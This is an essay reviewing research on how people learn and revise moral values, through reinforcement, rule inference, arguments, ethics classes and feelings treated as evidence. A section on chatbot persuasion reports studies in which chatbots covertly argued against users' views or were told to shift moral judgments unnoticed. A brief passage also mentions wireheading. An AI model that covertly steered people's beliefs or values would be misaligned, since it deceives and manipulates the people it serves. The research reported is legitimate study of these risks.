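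A defender of the belief account can also argue that the participants were responding to evidence. They learned more if they found the outcomes plausible and informative about the real world, as people revising a belief would. They also learned more if the outcomes affected them emotionally, which a reinforcement theorist would expect. In Maier and colleagues' theory, the reward that drives this learning is the person's judgment of how morally good or bad their decision was. People therefore need some moral values before they can learn this way. For example, someone who sees honesty lead to disaster may trust honesty less as a policy, but only because they already care about what the disaster destroyed.

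In a follow-up, *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning*, Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues combined a moral dilemma with Lockwood and colleagues' design. They asked 130 people to direct a runaway wagon 125 times. One track led to a reservoir, where an explosion could infect about 100 people with a disease that kills 2% of them. The other was closed, and a colleague was working on it. The railway's computer sometimes sent the wagon the wrong way. Participants used both kinds of learning and gave slightly more weight to the model-free kind. This supplies some of the model-free evidence missing from the earlier experiments, but the effects were small. When the computer had worked properly, people repeated their choice 90% of the time after a good outcome and 87% after a bad one. Tahmasebi and colleagues also acknowledge that participants might have been learning which key to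 press.

People can learn even arbitrary moral rules from feedback. *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’* (2025) found that participants formed a dominant response within 30 trials and carried it over to situations without feedback. This shows how quickly people learn what others will call right, but the participants may not have come to care about doing it.

What people learn from an outcome also depends on which part of it they notice. UC Irvine's *Learning How to Make Moral Decisions* (2026) summarises a talk by Falk Lieder, who described how people who attended to their past actions' effects on distant strangers gave strangers more weight later, while people who attended mainly to their own group became more tribal. Guided reflection on the most important consequences of a past decision also made people more willing to help strangers in need. Ruth's breakfasts had always affected pigs,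 but she learned nothing from those effects until her friend's argument, because she had not been thinking about pigs.

### Working out a rule from examples

If moral judgment requires rules, as Ayars suggests, children need some way to learn them. Parents seldom explain exactly what a rule covers, so some theorists have concluded that the main rules must be inborn. In 2016 the philosopher Shaun Nichols and colleagues, including Ayars, argued that children could instead infer the rules from examples, much as they infer what a word means. A child who hears "dog" only when a Dalmatian is nearby has reason to suspect that the word means Dalmatians, because if it meant all dogs, the child would probably have heard it used for other breeds too.

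Suppose a girl is trying to work out whether the rule at home is "don't hurt your brother" or "don't let your brother get hurt". The first rule forbids 10 kinds of event. The second forbids those 10 and another 10 in which she merely stands by. If her parents' scoldings are a random sample of the things forbidden, any particular one has a probability of 1/10 under the narrow rule and 1/20 under the wide one. After three scoldings, all for hurting him, the evidence favours the narrow rule by

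(1/10)³ ÷ (1/20)³ = 8 to 1

If she began with no preference, she should now be about 89% sure of the narrow rule. She reached this conclusion by weighing evidence, and she would have learned just as much if her sister had been the one scolded.

Nichols and colleagues found that adults needed even less. After one example of someone breaking an unfamiliar rule by deliberately causing an outcome, they tended to conclude that the rule did not forbid allowing that outcome. In the calculation above, one example favours the narrow rule by only 2 to 1, so they probably already expected rules to be narrow. Ayars and Nichols reported in 2017 that this expectation can change. People who had first learned three rules against allowing something were more likely to think a new rule also forbade allowing an outcome.

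This explains the distinction between causing and allowing harm better than it explains the distinction between intended and foreseen harm. The child who knowingly broke the things on the shelf was scolded for something that a rule against intended harm doesn't cover. If such scoldings are common, they are a problem for Nichols's approach as well as for Cushman's.

A person can also infer a rule without valuing what it protects. A new pupil can work out that the school forbids running in the corridors without thinking that running is wrong. Nichols argues that moral rules seem different from other rules because feelings support them. On this view, a moral value combines a belief about what is forbidden with a feeling about it, and the feeling may have come from reinforcement.

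### Feelings that learn

Railton objects to treating such feelings as mere products of conditioning. People continually build mental models of the world, including how good or bad things are for themselves and others, and correct those models when their expectations fail. Railton compares a moral intuition to a native speaker's sense that a sentence is ungrammatical. That sense comes quickly, and the speaker may be unable to explain it, but it draws on a great deal of past experience.

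Railton's best example for Ruth's case is children who become vegetarian on their own, some from about the age of six, in families that eat meat. They cite animal suffering as their reason more often than children from vegetarian families do. It is hard to see how approval could have taught them this when their families were eating meat. Railton thinks they extended a concern about harm they had already learned from other cases. The main source of that concern is empathy, since imagining someone else's pain partly activates the same brain areas as feeling one's own.

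Some of Railton's evidence about infants now looks weaker. He cites experiments in which babies watched puppet shows and preferred puppets that helped others. When 37 laboratories later jointly repeated the basic experiment, babies chose the helpful puppet only about half the time. The evidence about older children and adults doesn't depend on this result.

A reinforcement theorist could accept most of Railton's account, because it relies partly on reinforcement learning. The two sides disagree about what a child learns from another creature's pain. In Cushman's theory, if a child pushes someone who then cries, the tears act as a punishment that makes the child less likely to push again. Railton thinks the child also learns from the tears what pushing does to someone, and can apply that knowledge to cases that look quite different. If Railton is right, an aversion to cruelty can be well or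 badly founded, even in a child who could not state it as a belief.

It can be badly founded because experience is often unrepresentative. Railton traces much prejudice to this, since children meet only some of the people in their society, and in unequal circumstances. He thinks the most reliable remedy is to change the experience, especially by having people from different groups work together towards a common goal. This can weaken people's automatic bias even if they still express prejudice. They are then much like Huck, who grew attached to Jim during their weeks on the raft but kept the principles he had grown up with.

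## Do arguments change what people value and do?

Ruth stopped eating meat because she couldn't answer a friend's argument. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) gave hundreds of students much the same argument and then checked what they bought to eat. Cokelet and Singer expected the students to buy less meat, but Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change, because in his earlier research ethics professors had reported eating meat about as often as other professors.

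### A class on the ethics of meat

The students came from four large introductory philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. For one week in 2017, about half of the discussion groups covered the ethics of eating meat and the rest covered charitable giving. The meat groups read a ten-page article by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that the pleasure of eating meat doesn't justify the suffering of animals on factory farms. They then discussed it for fifty minutes with a teaching assistant. They could also watch an eleven-minute video with factory farm footage, and a third of them watched all of it.

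About a week later, 43% of the meat groups agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity groups. Schwitzgebel and colleagues also obtained 13,642 campus food receipts for 495 of the students, who didn't know anyone would look at their purchases. Among purchases of at least $4.99, about the price of a cheeseburger, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat groups and stayed at 52% in the charity groups. The change lasted at least several weeks.

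Hardly anyone went as far as Ruth. Among the students with enough receipts to judge, only one clearly changed from buying meat to buying none, and the rest of the drop came from many people cutting down a little. The students also received $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant with several vegan dishes, and the meals they bought with these showed no change. Of those who used the vouchers, 18 out of 185 in the meat groups bought a meatless meal, as did 18 out of 188 in the charity groups. With so few vouchers used, a difference of five percentage points could have gone undetected.

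Students who condemned factory-farmed meat bought only slightly less of it than other students (a correlation of −0.13). The difference should have been much larger if the class had changed purchases by changing opinions. Gaps in the receipts would weaken any such correlation, but the result still allows for causes other than a change of opinion. For example, all the teaching assistants in the meat groups were vegetarians, and students may have copied them. According to Scientific American, the three philosophers disagree about how much the argument itself mattered.

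Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer tried to narrow down the causes in a follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023). They had 730 students read and discuss Rachels's article. About half also watched the film in class, and this time most of the teaching assistants ate meat. At the end of the class, students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours.

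| | With the film | Without the film | Students outside the courses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical | 35% before, 51% after | 37% before, 56% after | not asked |
| Pledged to avoid it for 24 hours | 36% | 41% | not asked |
| Purchases containing meat | 30% before, 21% after | 30% before, 25% after | 31% before, 30% after |

Reading and calm discussion changed students' opinions as much without the film as with it, and students of meat-eating teachers cut their meat purchases about as much as students of vegetarian ones. So neither upsetting footage nor a vegetarian teacher seems to be necessary for these effects. Purchases fell further among students who saw the film, but receipts were available for only 113 students, and the difference could easily be due to chance. If it is real, the film may have made meat less appealing without changing opinions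 any further.

Classmates may have mattered more than teachers. The share of students who pledged ranged from 5% in one discussion group to 79% in another. One teaching assistant reported that a student stood up and announced they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others. Every group also read the article, so the experiment can't show what effect the film or the classmates would have had without an argument.

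Rachels's argument combines a claim about facts, that factory farms cause immense suffering, with a claim about value, that a pleasant taste doesn't justify it. A student who already accepted the claim about value could have learned only the facts. Their new opinion of meat would then follow from an old value, just as people in Mann and Ferguson's experiments changed their opinion of the man breaking into houses when they learned he was rescuing children. Schwitzgebel and colleagues think most students had already met some arguments for vegetarianism, so the facts are less likely to have been new to them. But the questionnaire covered only the conclusion, so the answers don't show which claim persuaded anyone. Asking about each claim separately would help only partly, because *Motivated Political Reasoning*, an experiment with 1,500 people, found that people's moral values influence what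 they believe about the facts.

### Lessons with little or no effect

The follow-up also describes a 2020 study in which Andrew Jalil and colleagues taught economics students about the effects of meat on the climate and on health. Meat fell from about 58% to 54% of these students' purchases, then returned to roughly its old level by the end of the academic year. The lesson was mainly about facts, which the students had presumably not forgotten by the spring. Jalil and colleagues had receipts for a whole year, and the effect of the philosophy classes might also have faded over a longer period. Schwitzgebel and colleagues had hoped to track purchases for longer, but the pandemic closed the campus restaurants.

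The charity groups in the 2020 experiment had also read an argument, an article in which Singer says it is wrong to spend hundreds of dollars on luxuries when the money could save a life. Afterwards these students were *less* inclined than students who had discussed meat to say they would avoid spending large amounts on luxuries. They may have resented the challenge, or the article may have made them realise how much they would have to give up. Like Rachels, Singer argues that someone's enjoyment doesn't justify leaving others to suffer. People's willingness to accept such an argument may depend partly on how much they would have to sacrifice.

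Schwitzgebel's *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2013) reviewed earlier studies of honesty in the laboratory and donations to student charities. The studies suggested that ethics teaching has no overall effect on conduct, but there were only four. Longer exposure to moral arguments doesn't seem to change conduct much either. In a survey described in Faunalytics' *Do Ethicists Eat Less Meat?*, almost 60% of ethics professors said that eating mammal meat was wrong, compared with just under 45% of other philosophers and 19.6% of professors in other subjects. The three groups differed much less in what they ate.

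The professors' opinions look like sincere beliefs about value that have little influence on their behaviour. Gregory could answer that the professors believe eating meat is wrong but see only a weak reason to give it up. Schwitzgebel has suggested that ethicists may take their habits from the people around them, whatever they conclude about ethics. If so, students might change more easily than professors because a class discussion also changes what students think their classmates approve of.

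### Condemning something without a reason

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt has argued that people usually feel at once that something is wrong and then look for reasons to support that judgment. In 2000 Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy interviewed students about a story in which an adult brother and sister have sex once. The pair use two kinds of contraception, tell nobody, and feel closer afterwards. Most students said this was wrong, and many mentioned the risk of birth defects or emotional harm. When the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled these out, they often gave up the reason but still said the act was wrong, though they couldn't explain why. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding.

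If the students had condemned the siblings because of the risk, they should have become less sure once they accepted that there was none. Their verdict seems to have been more like the poisoned man's aversion to lutefisk.

In 2015 Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman replied that participants did have reasons. Many did not believe the story's claim that the siblings would come to no harm. Others thought that breaking this kind of moral rule is wrong even when it harms nobody. When the researchers excluded everyone who held either view, hardly anyone was left who condemned the siblings for no reason. So what looked like a bare feeling could have been a belief about the facts or a general belief about right and wrong.

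However, people can easily agree with a reason that an experimenter suggests. Cillian McHugh and colleagues replied in 2020 that a reason should count only if people also mention it unprompted and apply it consistently to other cases. Few people met this standard, and dumbfounding reappeared. The standard is a good test of whether a stated reason produced the verdict, but failing it doesn't show that the verdict was only a feeling. As Railton's comparison with grammar suggests, an intuition can be well founded even if the person can't explain it.

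People may lack reasons even for values they hold openly. In three earlier experiments, Maio et al. asked people to analyse their reasons for particular values, which made the values change. This did not happen when the researchers first supplied supporting reasons. Neither account easily explains this result, because well-founded beliefs shouldn't shift when someone merely reviews the reasons for them, and urges shaped by reward shouldn't need reasons at all. The values look most like beliefs that people had adopted from others and never examined. Invented reasons can also affect opinions. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) found larger shifts among people who had made up arguments for answers they never gave.

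Haidt allows that arguments can change minds, mostly when they come from someone else and make the listener feel differently about the case. Ruth's friend may have done this by comparing pigs to dogs. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) reports that moral reasoning often fails to persuade people when it has no emotional effect. The students who discussed Rachels without seeing the film are only a partial counterexample, because Rachels describes suffering animals in some detail, which could have made them feel pity.

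### Freedom for whom?

In the late 1960s, the psychologist Milton Rokeach tried to change students' values. He had them rank 18 values, including freedom and equality, then told them that students typically ranked freedom high and equality low. According to Brown's *Attitude Change and Values* (1972), he told them this meant that students wanted freedom for themselves but not for other people. Rokeach added that opponents of civil rights showed the largest gap between the two rankings.

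Many students later ranked equality higher, and the change was still detectable after more than a year. The students were also more likely than a control group to respond when the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, invited them to join. The message contained no new facts about race or discrimination, so a change in what the students cared about is more plausible here than in the meat classes.

Rokeach defined a value as "an enduring belief" (quoted in Hollen), but he explained the experiments by a feeling, dissatisfaction with oneself. According to Rokeach, people feel it when their behavior conflicts with how they see themselves, and they change their values to feel better. A defender of the belief account could say that the dissatisfaction only got the students to notice a mistake. On this view, if freedom matters, it matters for everyone, and the students had not been thinking about everyone.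 But ranking freedom above equality isn't a contradiction, and a student could have replied that both were important.

Brown's own experiments also favour the explanation based on feeling. When he repeated the procedure with a subject other than civil rights, the effect disappeared. He concluded that the original message had worked by making students feel selfish. Waller (1994), in *Dual-Processing in Value Self-Confrontation*, found the method equally effective whether or not students enjoyed effortful thinking. This is weak evidence against an explanation based on careful reasoning, because the message was simple enough for anyone to follow.

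The method has also worked outside Rokeach's laboratory. Schwartz and Inbar-Saban (1988), in *Value Self-Confrontation as a Method to Aid in Weight Loss*, had found that successful dieters, unlike unsuccessful ones, tended to value wisdom above happiness. They randomly assigned 87 overweight adults to hear about such differences, join a discussion group, or receive no treatment. Those who heard about the differences lost more weight. What they heard gave them a reason to think that ranking wisdom higher would help them lose weight, but no new argument that wisdom is better than happiness. They may also simply have wanted to resemble the successful dieters.

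Later research suggests that changing one value also changes related ones. In *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values*, Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues (2009) list numerous experiments in which Rokeach's method changed values, attitudes or behaviour. They then used the method themselves and measured its effect on values it had not mentioned. When people came to care more about one set of values, they also cared more about values that serve similar motives and less about those that serve opposing ones. For example, someone who comes to value equality more should also value world peace more and wealth less.

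Under Ruth's third test, a belief should spread to whatever the argument covers. A message about equality doesn't include the claim that wealth is unimportant, although someone who takes equality more seriously might reasonably conclude that it is. Maio and colleagues think the values change together because they serve the same motives, which fits the reinforcement account somewhat better. They also designed their experiment to promote opposing values in different people. The method can push people either way regardless of which values are right, so its success isn't evidence that participants have discovered a mistake.

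### Persuasion by chatbot

Researchers can now use chatbots to test arguments on thousands of people. Two studies from 2026 provide the clearest evidence of how much arguments influence people, although both measure something narrower than values.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. Compared with a neutral chat, elite debaters moved people about 8 points towards the proposal and AI moved them about 13. AI still had an advantage after the debaters received coaching, but lost it when it had to write messages as short as theirs and at their speed.

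AI seems to have been more persuasive because it made more factual claims, about 37 in a conversation, compared with 12 when its messages were short. The number of claims in a conversation strongly predicted how much people changed their views. Human persuaders who relied on stories, shared values or sympathetic questions did no better than those who relied on facts. This suggests people mostly changed their beliefs about what a policy would do, which they could do without changing their values. But inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and some people may have taken a long list of claims as a sign of a strong case. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

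In another of their experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with AI or with a professional fundraiser. Compared with a neutral chat, the fundraisers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and AI by about 21. The researchers had told the AI to explain what donations achieve, so a donor may always have cared about children and only learned how a small gift could help. Participants also rated AI higher than the fundraisers for stirring their emotions, so a change of feeling could have contributed. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

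*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) compared one open argument with a long series of hidden ones. The researchers recruited 3,160 people to use a custom-built chatbot for everyday tasks. After four weeks, one group's chatbot began to argue against their views on universal basic income (regular government payments to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks, then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. The hidden arguments shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36. For a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, that is about 1 percentage point compared with 21.

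There was too little repetition over the eight weeks to show that a single argument has more effect than repetition. Four in ten people never encountered a hidden argument, and the average person had two or three conversations that mentioned basic income. The hidden arguments were also much shorter, with a median of 54 words on the subject per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. They came up while people were thinking about something else, whereas people in the open conversation were attending to the question and gave their opinion immediately afterwards. A reinforcement theorist also would not expect a passing remark about welfare policy to work like evaluative conditioning, because it does not pair the policy with anything pleasant or unpleasant.

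Velez and colleagues combined questions about the policy with one about whether everyone should be guaranteed enough to live on. Only that last question is close to being about a value, so we can't tell from the combined score whether people changed their minds about fairness or about what the payments would do.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports a much smaller experiment that tested moral judgments directly. In it, 53 people rated moral scenarios and then discussed some of them with a chatbot instructed to change their judgments. They became stricter about some scenarios and more lenient about others, and the shifts were larger two weeks later. Conversations with a neutral chatbot did not change their judgments. The participants did not notice the attempt to persuade them, and found both chatbots equally convincing. Since they were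 judging particular cases, they could have come to see those cases differently while keeping the same values. They also did not change their views on punishment, though people who come to think an act is worse usually think it deserves a harsher penalty.

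## Can feelings be evidence about what a person values?

People revise their values after trying things as well as after hearing arguments. For example, someone might work for years towards a promotion, find the new job dull, and say, "I thought I wanted this, but I was wrong." In 2024 the AI researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell proposed that such a person is treating a feeling as evidence. In their view, people have beliefs about their own values, and the brain's reward signals are the evidence for those beliefs.

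People often say "I thought I wanted that," which reports a belief, whereas "I used to feel an urge for that" would report only a change. Partly because people talk this way, Wentworth and Lorell conclude that something in the mind works like beliefs about values. Facts about the world don't seem to settle how it ought to be, so it is unclear what could be evidence about values. Wentworth and Lorell propose that reward could be this evidence, which would also explain how reward shapes people's values without being the thing they value.

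These beliefs are about the person who holds them. Ruth's belief that she cares more about animals than about breakfast is an example, but her belief that raising pigs for bacon is wrong is not. The proposal therefore combines parts of both accounts. Reward shapes what people think they value, as a reinforcement theorist would expect, but people can also weigh a reward against other evidence and decide that it was misleading.

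### A plate of ant larvae

In Wentworth and Lorell's example, a person tastes a dish called escamoles without knowing what it is, enjoys it, and concludes that it is good. When they learn that escamoles are ant larvae, they picture the larvae squirming, feel disgusted, and think less of the dish. Then they hear that escamoles are very healthy. They already value health, so their estimate of the dish goes up again without any new feeling. Finally, they consider that their disgust may reveal little about what they value, because they know they are automatically averse to putting insects in their mouth. They undo part of the earlier drop, though they may still feel some disgust.

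A reinforcement theorist can easily explain everything before the last step. The news about health, for example, changes what the person expects to get, just as the news about Ruth's café does. In the last step, the person does what statisticians call explaining away, which means discounting evidence for one cause after learning that another cause produced it. A wet lawn is evidence of rain, but much weaker evidence once you learn the sprinkler was on.

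Suppose that, before the disgust, the person thinks there is a 0.5 chance that they value the dish. There is a 0.1 chance that an inborn aversion to insects is active, whatever they value, and if it is active they are certain to feel disgust. If it isn't, the chance of disgust is 0.1 if they value the dish and 0.8 if they don't. The overall chance of disgust is then

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 if they value the dish

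0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82 if they don't

Since the two possibilities started out equally likely, the chance that they value the dish falls to 0.19 ÷ (0.19 + 0.82), or about 0.19. Further evidence can raise or lower it.

| What the person then learns about the aversion | Chance that they value the dish |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.19 |
| It was active | 0.50 |
| It was probably active (80% sure) | 0.42 |
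| It was not active | 0.11 |

If the aversion was active, the person would have felt disgust either way, so the disgust is no evidence and the estimate returns to 0.5. If they are only 80% sure the aversion was active, they undo most of the drop, as in Wentworth and Lorell's story.

Treating feelings as evidence helps explain feelings that outlast a change of mind. The man who vomited after eating poisoned lutefisk can blame the poison and conclude that he likes lutefisk, even while the taste still sickens him. He doesn't have to hold two contradictory beliefs, as he seemed to on Gregory's view that desires are beliefs about reasons. By the same calculation, if Ruth treats her late nausea as a sign of how much she minds eating pigs, she should become less sure that she minds when she hears that humans may have evolved a default disgust at all meat.

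But the calculation assumes that the aversion is separate from the person's values. Wentworth and Lorell's model treats a reluctant sadist the same way. He enjoys hurting people, attributes this to a hardwired response, and becomes less inclined to think that he values hurting them. Yet sympathy is probably inborn too. If being hardwired were enough reason to discount a feeling, Ruth should discount her pity for pigs along with her appetite for bacon. So something other than a feeling's origin must determine whether it is evidence of a value.

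### Real in the way a fictional character is

Wentworth and Lorell's follow-up essay, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, suggests what that could be. They imagine a television showing a computer-generated object called a squirgle, which exists nowhere else. Viewers can still recognise the squirgle from one moment to the next, predict that a shiny spot on it will still be there later, and discover a scratch they had missed. The idea of a single object is useful because it summarises thousands of images that viewers would otherwise have to describe one by one. Readers can learn about Harry Potter in the same way, even though he is fictional.

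On this view, a person's values are whatever consistent set of preferences best summarises their reward signals. Suppose Ruth winces when someone kicks a dog, when a cook drops a lobster into boiling water and when a lorry full of pigs goes by. "Ruth minds animals suffering" covers all three reactions and predicts how she will react to the next case. Her pity then counts as evidence of a value because it fits a wide pattern, whatever caused it. But "Ruth likes salty, fatty food" also summarises many signals, so her taste for bacon probably counts as a value too.

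Wentworth and Lorell admit that the signals might have no compact summary. In that case, a sceptic would be right to say that people have no values to learn about.

The comparison clarifies the difference between a change in values and a change in beliefs about them. If the screen shows one squirgle for an hour and a different one afterwards, the squirgle has changed. If a viewer notices a feathery patch and then finds it in all the earlier images, only the viewer's beliefs have changed. Wentworth and Lorell cite ageing and pregnancy as real changes in values, because the body produces different rewards over a long period. As an example of a changed belief, they describe someone who thinks they value power until they have a chance to get it by stepping on others. The person feels more squeamish than expected, and realises they would have felt the same at any earlier time.

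If thinking about a slaughterhouse would have horrified Ruth at twenty, she was wrong about her values when she ate bacon happily. If she would have shrugged, her values have changed since. Whether eating bacon was wrong when she was twenty is a separate question.

The line between the two kinds of change also depends on how one describes the values. One reader of the essay brought up the rats that avoided salt until they were short of it, and thought it more insightful to say that they had always valued a healthy internal balance than that they had changed from disliking salt to valuing it. Wentworth and Lorell's test is whether one set of values summarises the rewards better than two. This test works well for the rats, whose need for salt explains both reactions. It is harder to apply to someone who loved loud concerts at twenty and prefers quiet at fifty. They may have valued one thing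 throughout, such as pleasant company, or two different things in turn.

### A hidden quantity behind the signal

de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, reaches a similar view by asking what in people corresponds to the reward in reinforcement learning. Reward has two jobs in that theory. It teaches the learner, so it should be simple enough for an inborn signal to provide. It is also what the learner is trying to get.

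Nativists identify reward with inborn signals produced by things like food, sex and injury. This explains how reward teaches, but it implies that science and love are only means to more of those signals. It also implies that the best life would be spent pressing a button that triggered them, which researchers call wireheading. On the goal-based view, reward is the achievement of acquired goals, such as proving a theorem or seeing one's children flourish. But people seem to need an earlier goal to learn a new one, which was also the problem with Ruth's goal of never harming an animal.

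In De Font-Reaulx's account, the mind learns from reward signals but pursues a hidden quantity called basic value. The signals are only evidence of that value. Similarly, people use light on the retina to judge how far away a tree is, but their judgment is about the tree, not the retina. Reasoning can also change the estimate of basic value. For example, someone who wants a doughnut might want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories.

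Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that Marcus Hutter and Tom Everitt had earlier developed an idealised version of this idea for artificial agents. Hutter and Everitt called it value reinforcement learning and meant it mainly as a way to prevent wireheading. An agent that treats reward as evidence has little reason to fake it, because it would learn nothing from faked reward.

De Font-Reaulx also states a condition under which temporal-difference learning, the method of correcting estimates by prediction errors, leads to accurate estimates. For any given situation, action and result, the signals must be right on average:

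average signal = basic value

Suppose a doughnut has a basic value of 0.2 for Ruth, and the signals she gets from doughnuts range from −0.1 to 0.5 but average 0.2. If she eats enough doughnuts and gives each new signal less weight than the last, her estimate of their value settles at 0.2. If sugar makes every signal 0.6 too high, her estimate settles at 0.8 instead, and eating more doughnuts won't correct it. This is de Font-Reaulx's own example of failure, in which the hidden target is healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar.

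Such failures may be common, since people's tastes developed when sugar was scarce. To correct for sugar, Ruth has to learn from another source that the signal is too high. She can check how far away a tree is by walking up to it, but to check the value of a doughnut she has to use other feelings, such as how sluggish she is in the afternoon, and her general opinion of health, which also rests partly on feelings. Comparing these helps if their errors differ, but she has no way to discover an error they all share.

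It is also unclear what would make an estimate of basic value accurate. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as the quantity that regulates motivation, and leaves open whether anything in the world corresponds to it. In De Font-Reaulx's example, Kurt does everything for the sake of holiness. We can explain his behaviour even if nothing is holy, but in that case no signal could be right on average about how holy things are, so the guarantee of accuracy would not apply to him.

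Unlike Wentworth and Lorell, de Font-Reaulx holds that the target never changes and that people only revise their estimates of it. This seems to imply that every change of taste is either a correction or a mistake. De Font-Reaulx can reply that basic value depends on the situation, so a loud concert may really be worth less to a person at fifty than it was when they were younger.

### Alexander chooses a purpose

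People might also use evidence to choose a value, as well as to discover one they already have. *The psychology of ultimate values* (Rigoli, 2021) gives the example of Alexander the Great deciding whether to devote his life to conquest, philosophy or luxury. He considers what each would have him do in different places, and how likely that is to bring inborn rewards such as admiration. The table shows Rigoli's probabilities of reward. The averages assume that Alexander expects to spend equal time in each place.

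| Purpose | On the battlefield | In the palace | In the public square | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conquest | Charge the enemy: 0.9 | Motivate the nobles: 0.4 | Parade: 0.9 | 0.73 |
| Philosophy | Flee: 0.2 | Talk to philosophers: 0.4 | Talk to philosophers: 0.5 | 0.37 |
| Luxury | Flee: 0.2 | Drink: 0.6 | Court women: 0.3 | 0.37 |

Rigoli's model takes reward as given and infers which purpose most likely produced it. In the example of Alexander, if he begins with no preference among three purposes, the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to conquest and 0.25 to each of the other two. Once he has chosen conquest, he pursues it for its own sake, even in the palace, where drinking would be more rewarding.

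Alexander could be mistaken about this. If he ended up spending his whole life in the palace, luxury would have served him better, and he could reason his way to the conclusion that he had been wrong to devote himself to conquest. But his mistake would be about what brings him reward. The people he conquered matter to the calculation only if their suffering affects his own inborn feelings, which Rigoli allows is possible.

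### Who decides that a signal is faulty?

Wentworth and Lorell also use the television to explain why people dismiss some rewards. If half the screen turns solid blue, viewers blame the television and don't conclude that half the squirgle has become a blue square. Similarly, someone who feels a rush from a drug blames the drug and doesn't conclude their values have suddenly changed.

In a comment on the essay, Steven Byrnes replies that some people say the drug is awesome. They may know as much about its chemistry as those who say it has hijacked their brain. On Byrnes's theory of valence, the two groups differ in whether they like the thought of themselves taking the drug. "Unreliable" would then be a label for urges people have already disowned. Byrnes also describes someone whose allergy pill makes them more and more tired. At first they resent the pill for interfering with their work.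 Later they say they are just tired, give up on their resolutions and go to bed. They knew about the pill all along, but they stopped treating the tiredness as interference.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that their model can accommodate this, because a person can put one value on a drug and another on being someone who takes it. That is true, but it doesn't explain why only some people discount the rush as evidence of what they value. A better defence is that contented users value the pleasure itself, so the rush is good evidence of their values whatever caused it. But then people have to know something about their values before they can tell which feelings to trust.

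Byrnes also doubts that there is anything for people to learn about. Learning about one's values suggests that one's beliefs are getting closer to some fact. In *Valence & Normativity*, Byrnes contrasts moral reflection with mathematics. If someone likes certain axioms and whatever follows from them, there is a definite set of theorems for them to like, whereas moral reflection may have no fixed endpoint and could even go round in circles. Wentworth answers that human values are not a single thing, and that some of a person's estimates may represent something real while others don't. This is a reasonable reply, but it requires making the case separately for each value.

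Another reader of the essay imagines a person whose brain loses all its reward signals and who is given a controller to program new ones. They would probably try to restore the old signals, so their values would determine their rewards, not the other way round. The essay's defence compares this to a messaging company that loses its database and rebuilds it from temporary copies, even though the database is the authoritative record in normal operation. However, some people act against their reward signals without any such breakdown. A hunger striker endures weeks of unpleasant signals for a conviction, and few people would say that the hunger was evidence against the conviction.

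### Feelings that other people put there

Upbringing affects what a person feels. A child whose friends admire hard work may come to enjoy doing their duty. The same child might have come to enjoy solving puzzles instead if their parents had given them puzzles to solve. In either case the child could read their own feelings accurately, but the values they found would depend on who had been around them.

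In *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025), Wentworth separates people's values from whatever others tell them to value. Wentworth says that to find their own values, people should imagine things and notice which feel "yummy", meaning that the thought fills them with longing. Wentworth's own list includes a great night of dancing and a mathematical theory of how minds work. The essay gives the example of a gay man who grew up hearing that men should not be attracted to men. Such teaching seldom removes the attraction, but it may add shame. He could take the shame as a sign that he doesn't really want men, and later explain it away as a product of what people taught him.

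This example works well because the attraction survives the teaching. Byrnes offers a harder one, a twelve-year-old girl who loves a style of dress she picked up from older teenagers and celebrities. The style feels wonderful to her, and she would be insulted to hear that she was only copying. Wentworth replies that the style is one of her values if it appeals to her in itself, but not if she is mostly anxious about fitting in or longing to be liked. Once other people's influence has changed what produces the feeling, Wentworth accepts the result as part of her actual values. He says the same about people who longed for communism so much that they endured torture for it. Such an influence can overwrite a person's values, as heroin can, and people have reason to avoid that beforehand but no particular reason to undo it afterwards.

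The reply is consistent, but it leaves little room for some of the most important revisions. By this test, a slaveholder brought up to feel warmly about his way of life would be right to think he valued it. If he later became an abolitionist, his values would have changed, and he could say "I was wrong" only if he had felt sympathy for enslaved people all along and ignored it. The comparison with heroin also fits poorly with treating a drug rush as a faulty signal. Wentworth and Lorell could say that a rush is brief, whereas years of addiction change a person's rewards as thoroughly as ageing does. But Frankfurt's unwilling addict would deny that the craving had become a value, however long it lasted.

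Longing is also an unreliable guide to what people care about. One reader of Wentworth's essay sincerely values helping sick friends, but feels only annoyance at the thought of driving over with their groceries. Most people feel nothing about having somewhere to sleep, though they would be desperate without it. Wentworth could reply that these people are imagining the wrong thing. He says his own first reaction to the theory of minds is a mild "ugh", because he has tried and failed to produce one, and that he feels longing only when he imagines it finished. Similarly, the reader might feel something at the thought of the friend being well fed. But then people have to decide which imagined scene shows what they care about before they can use the feeling as evidence.

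### Arguing for an answer one never gave

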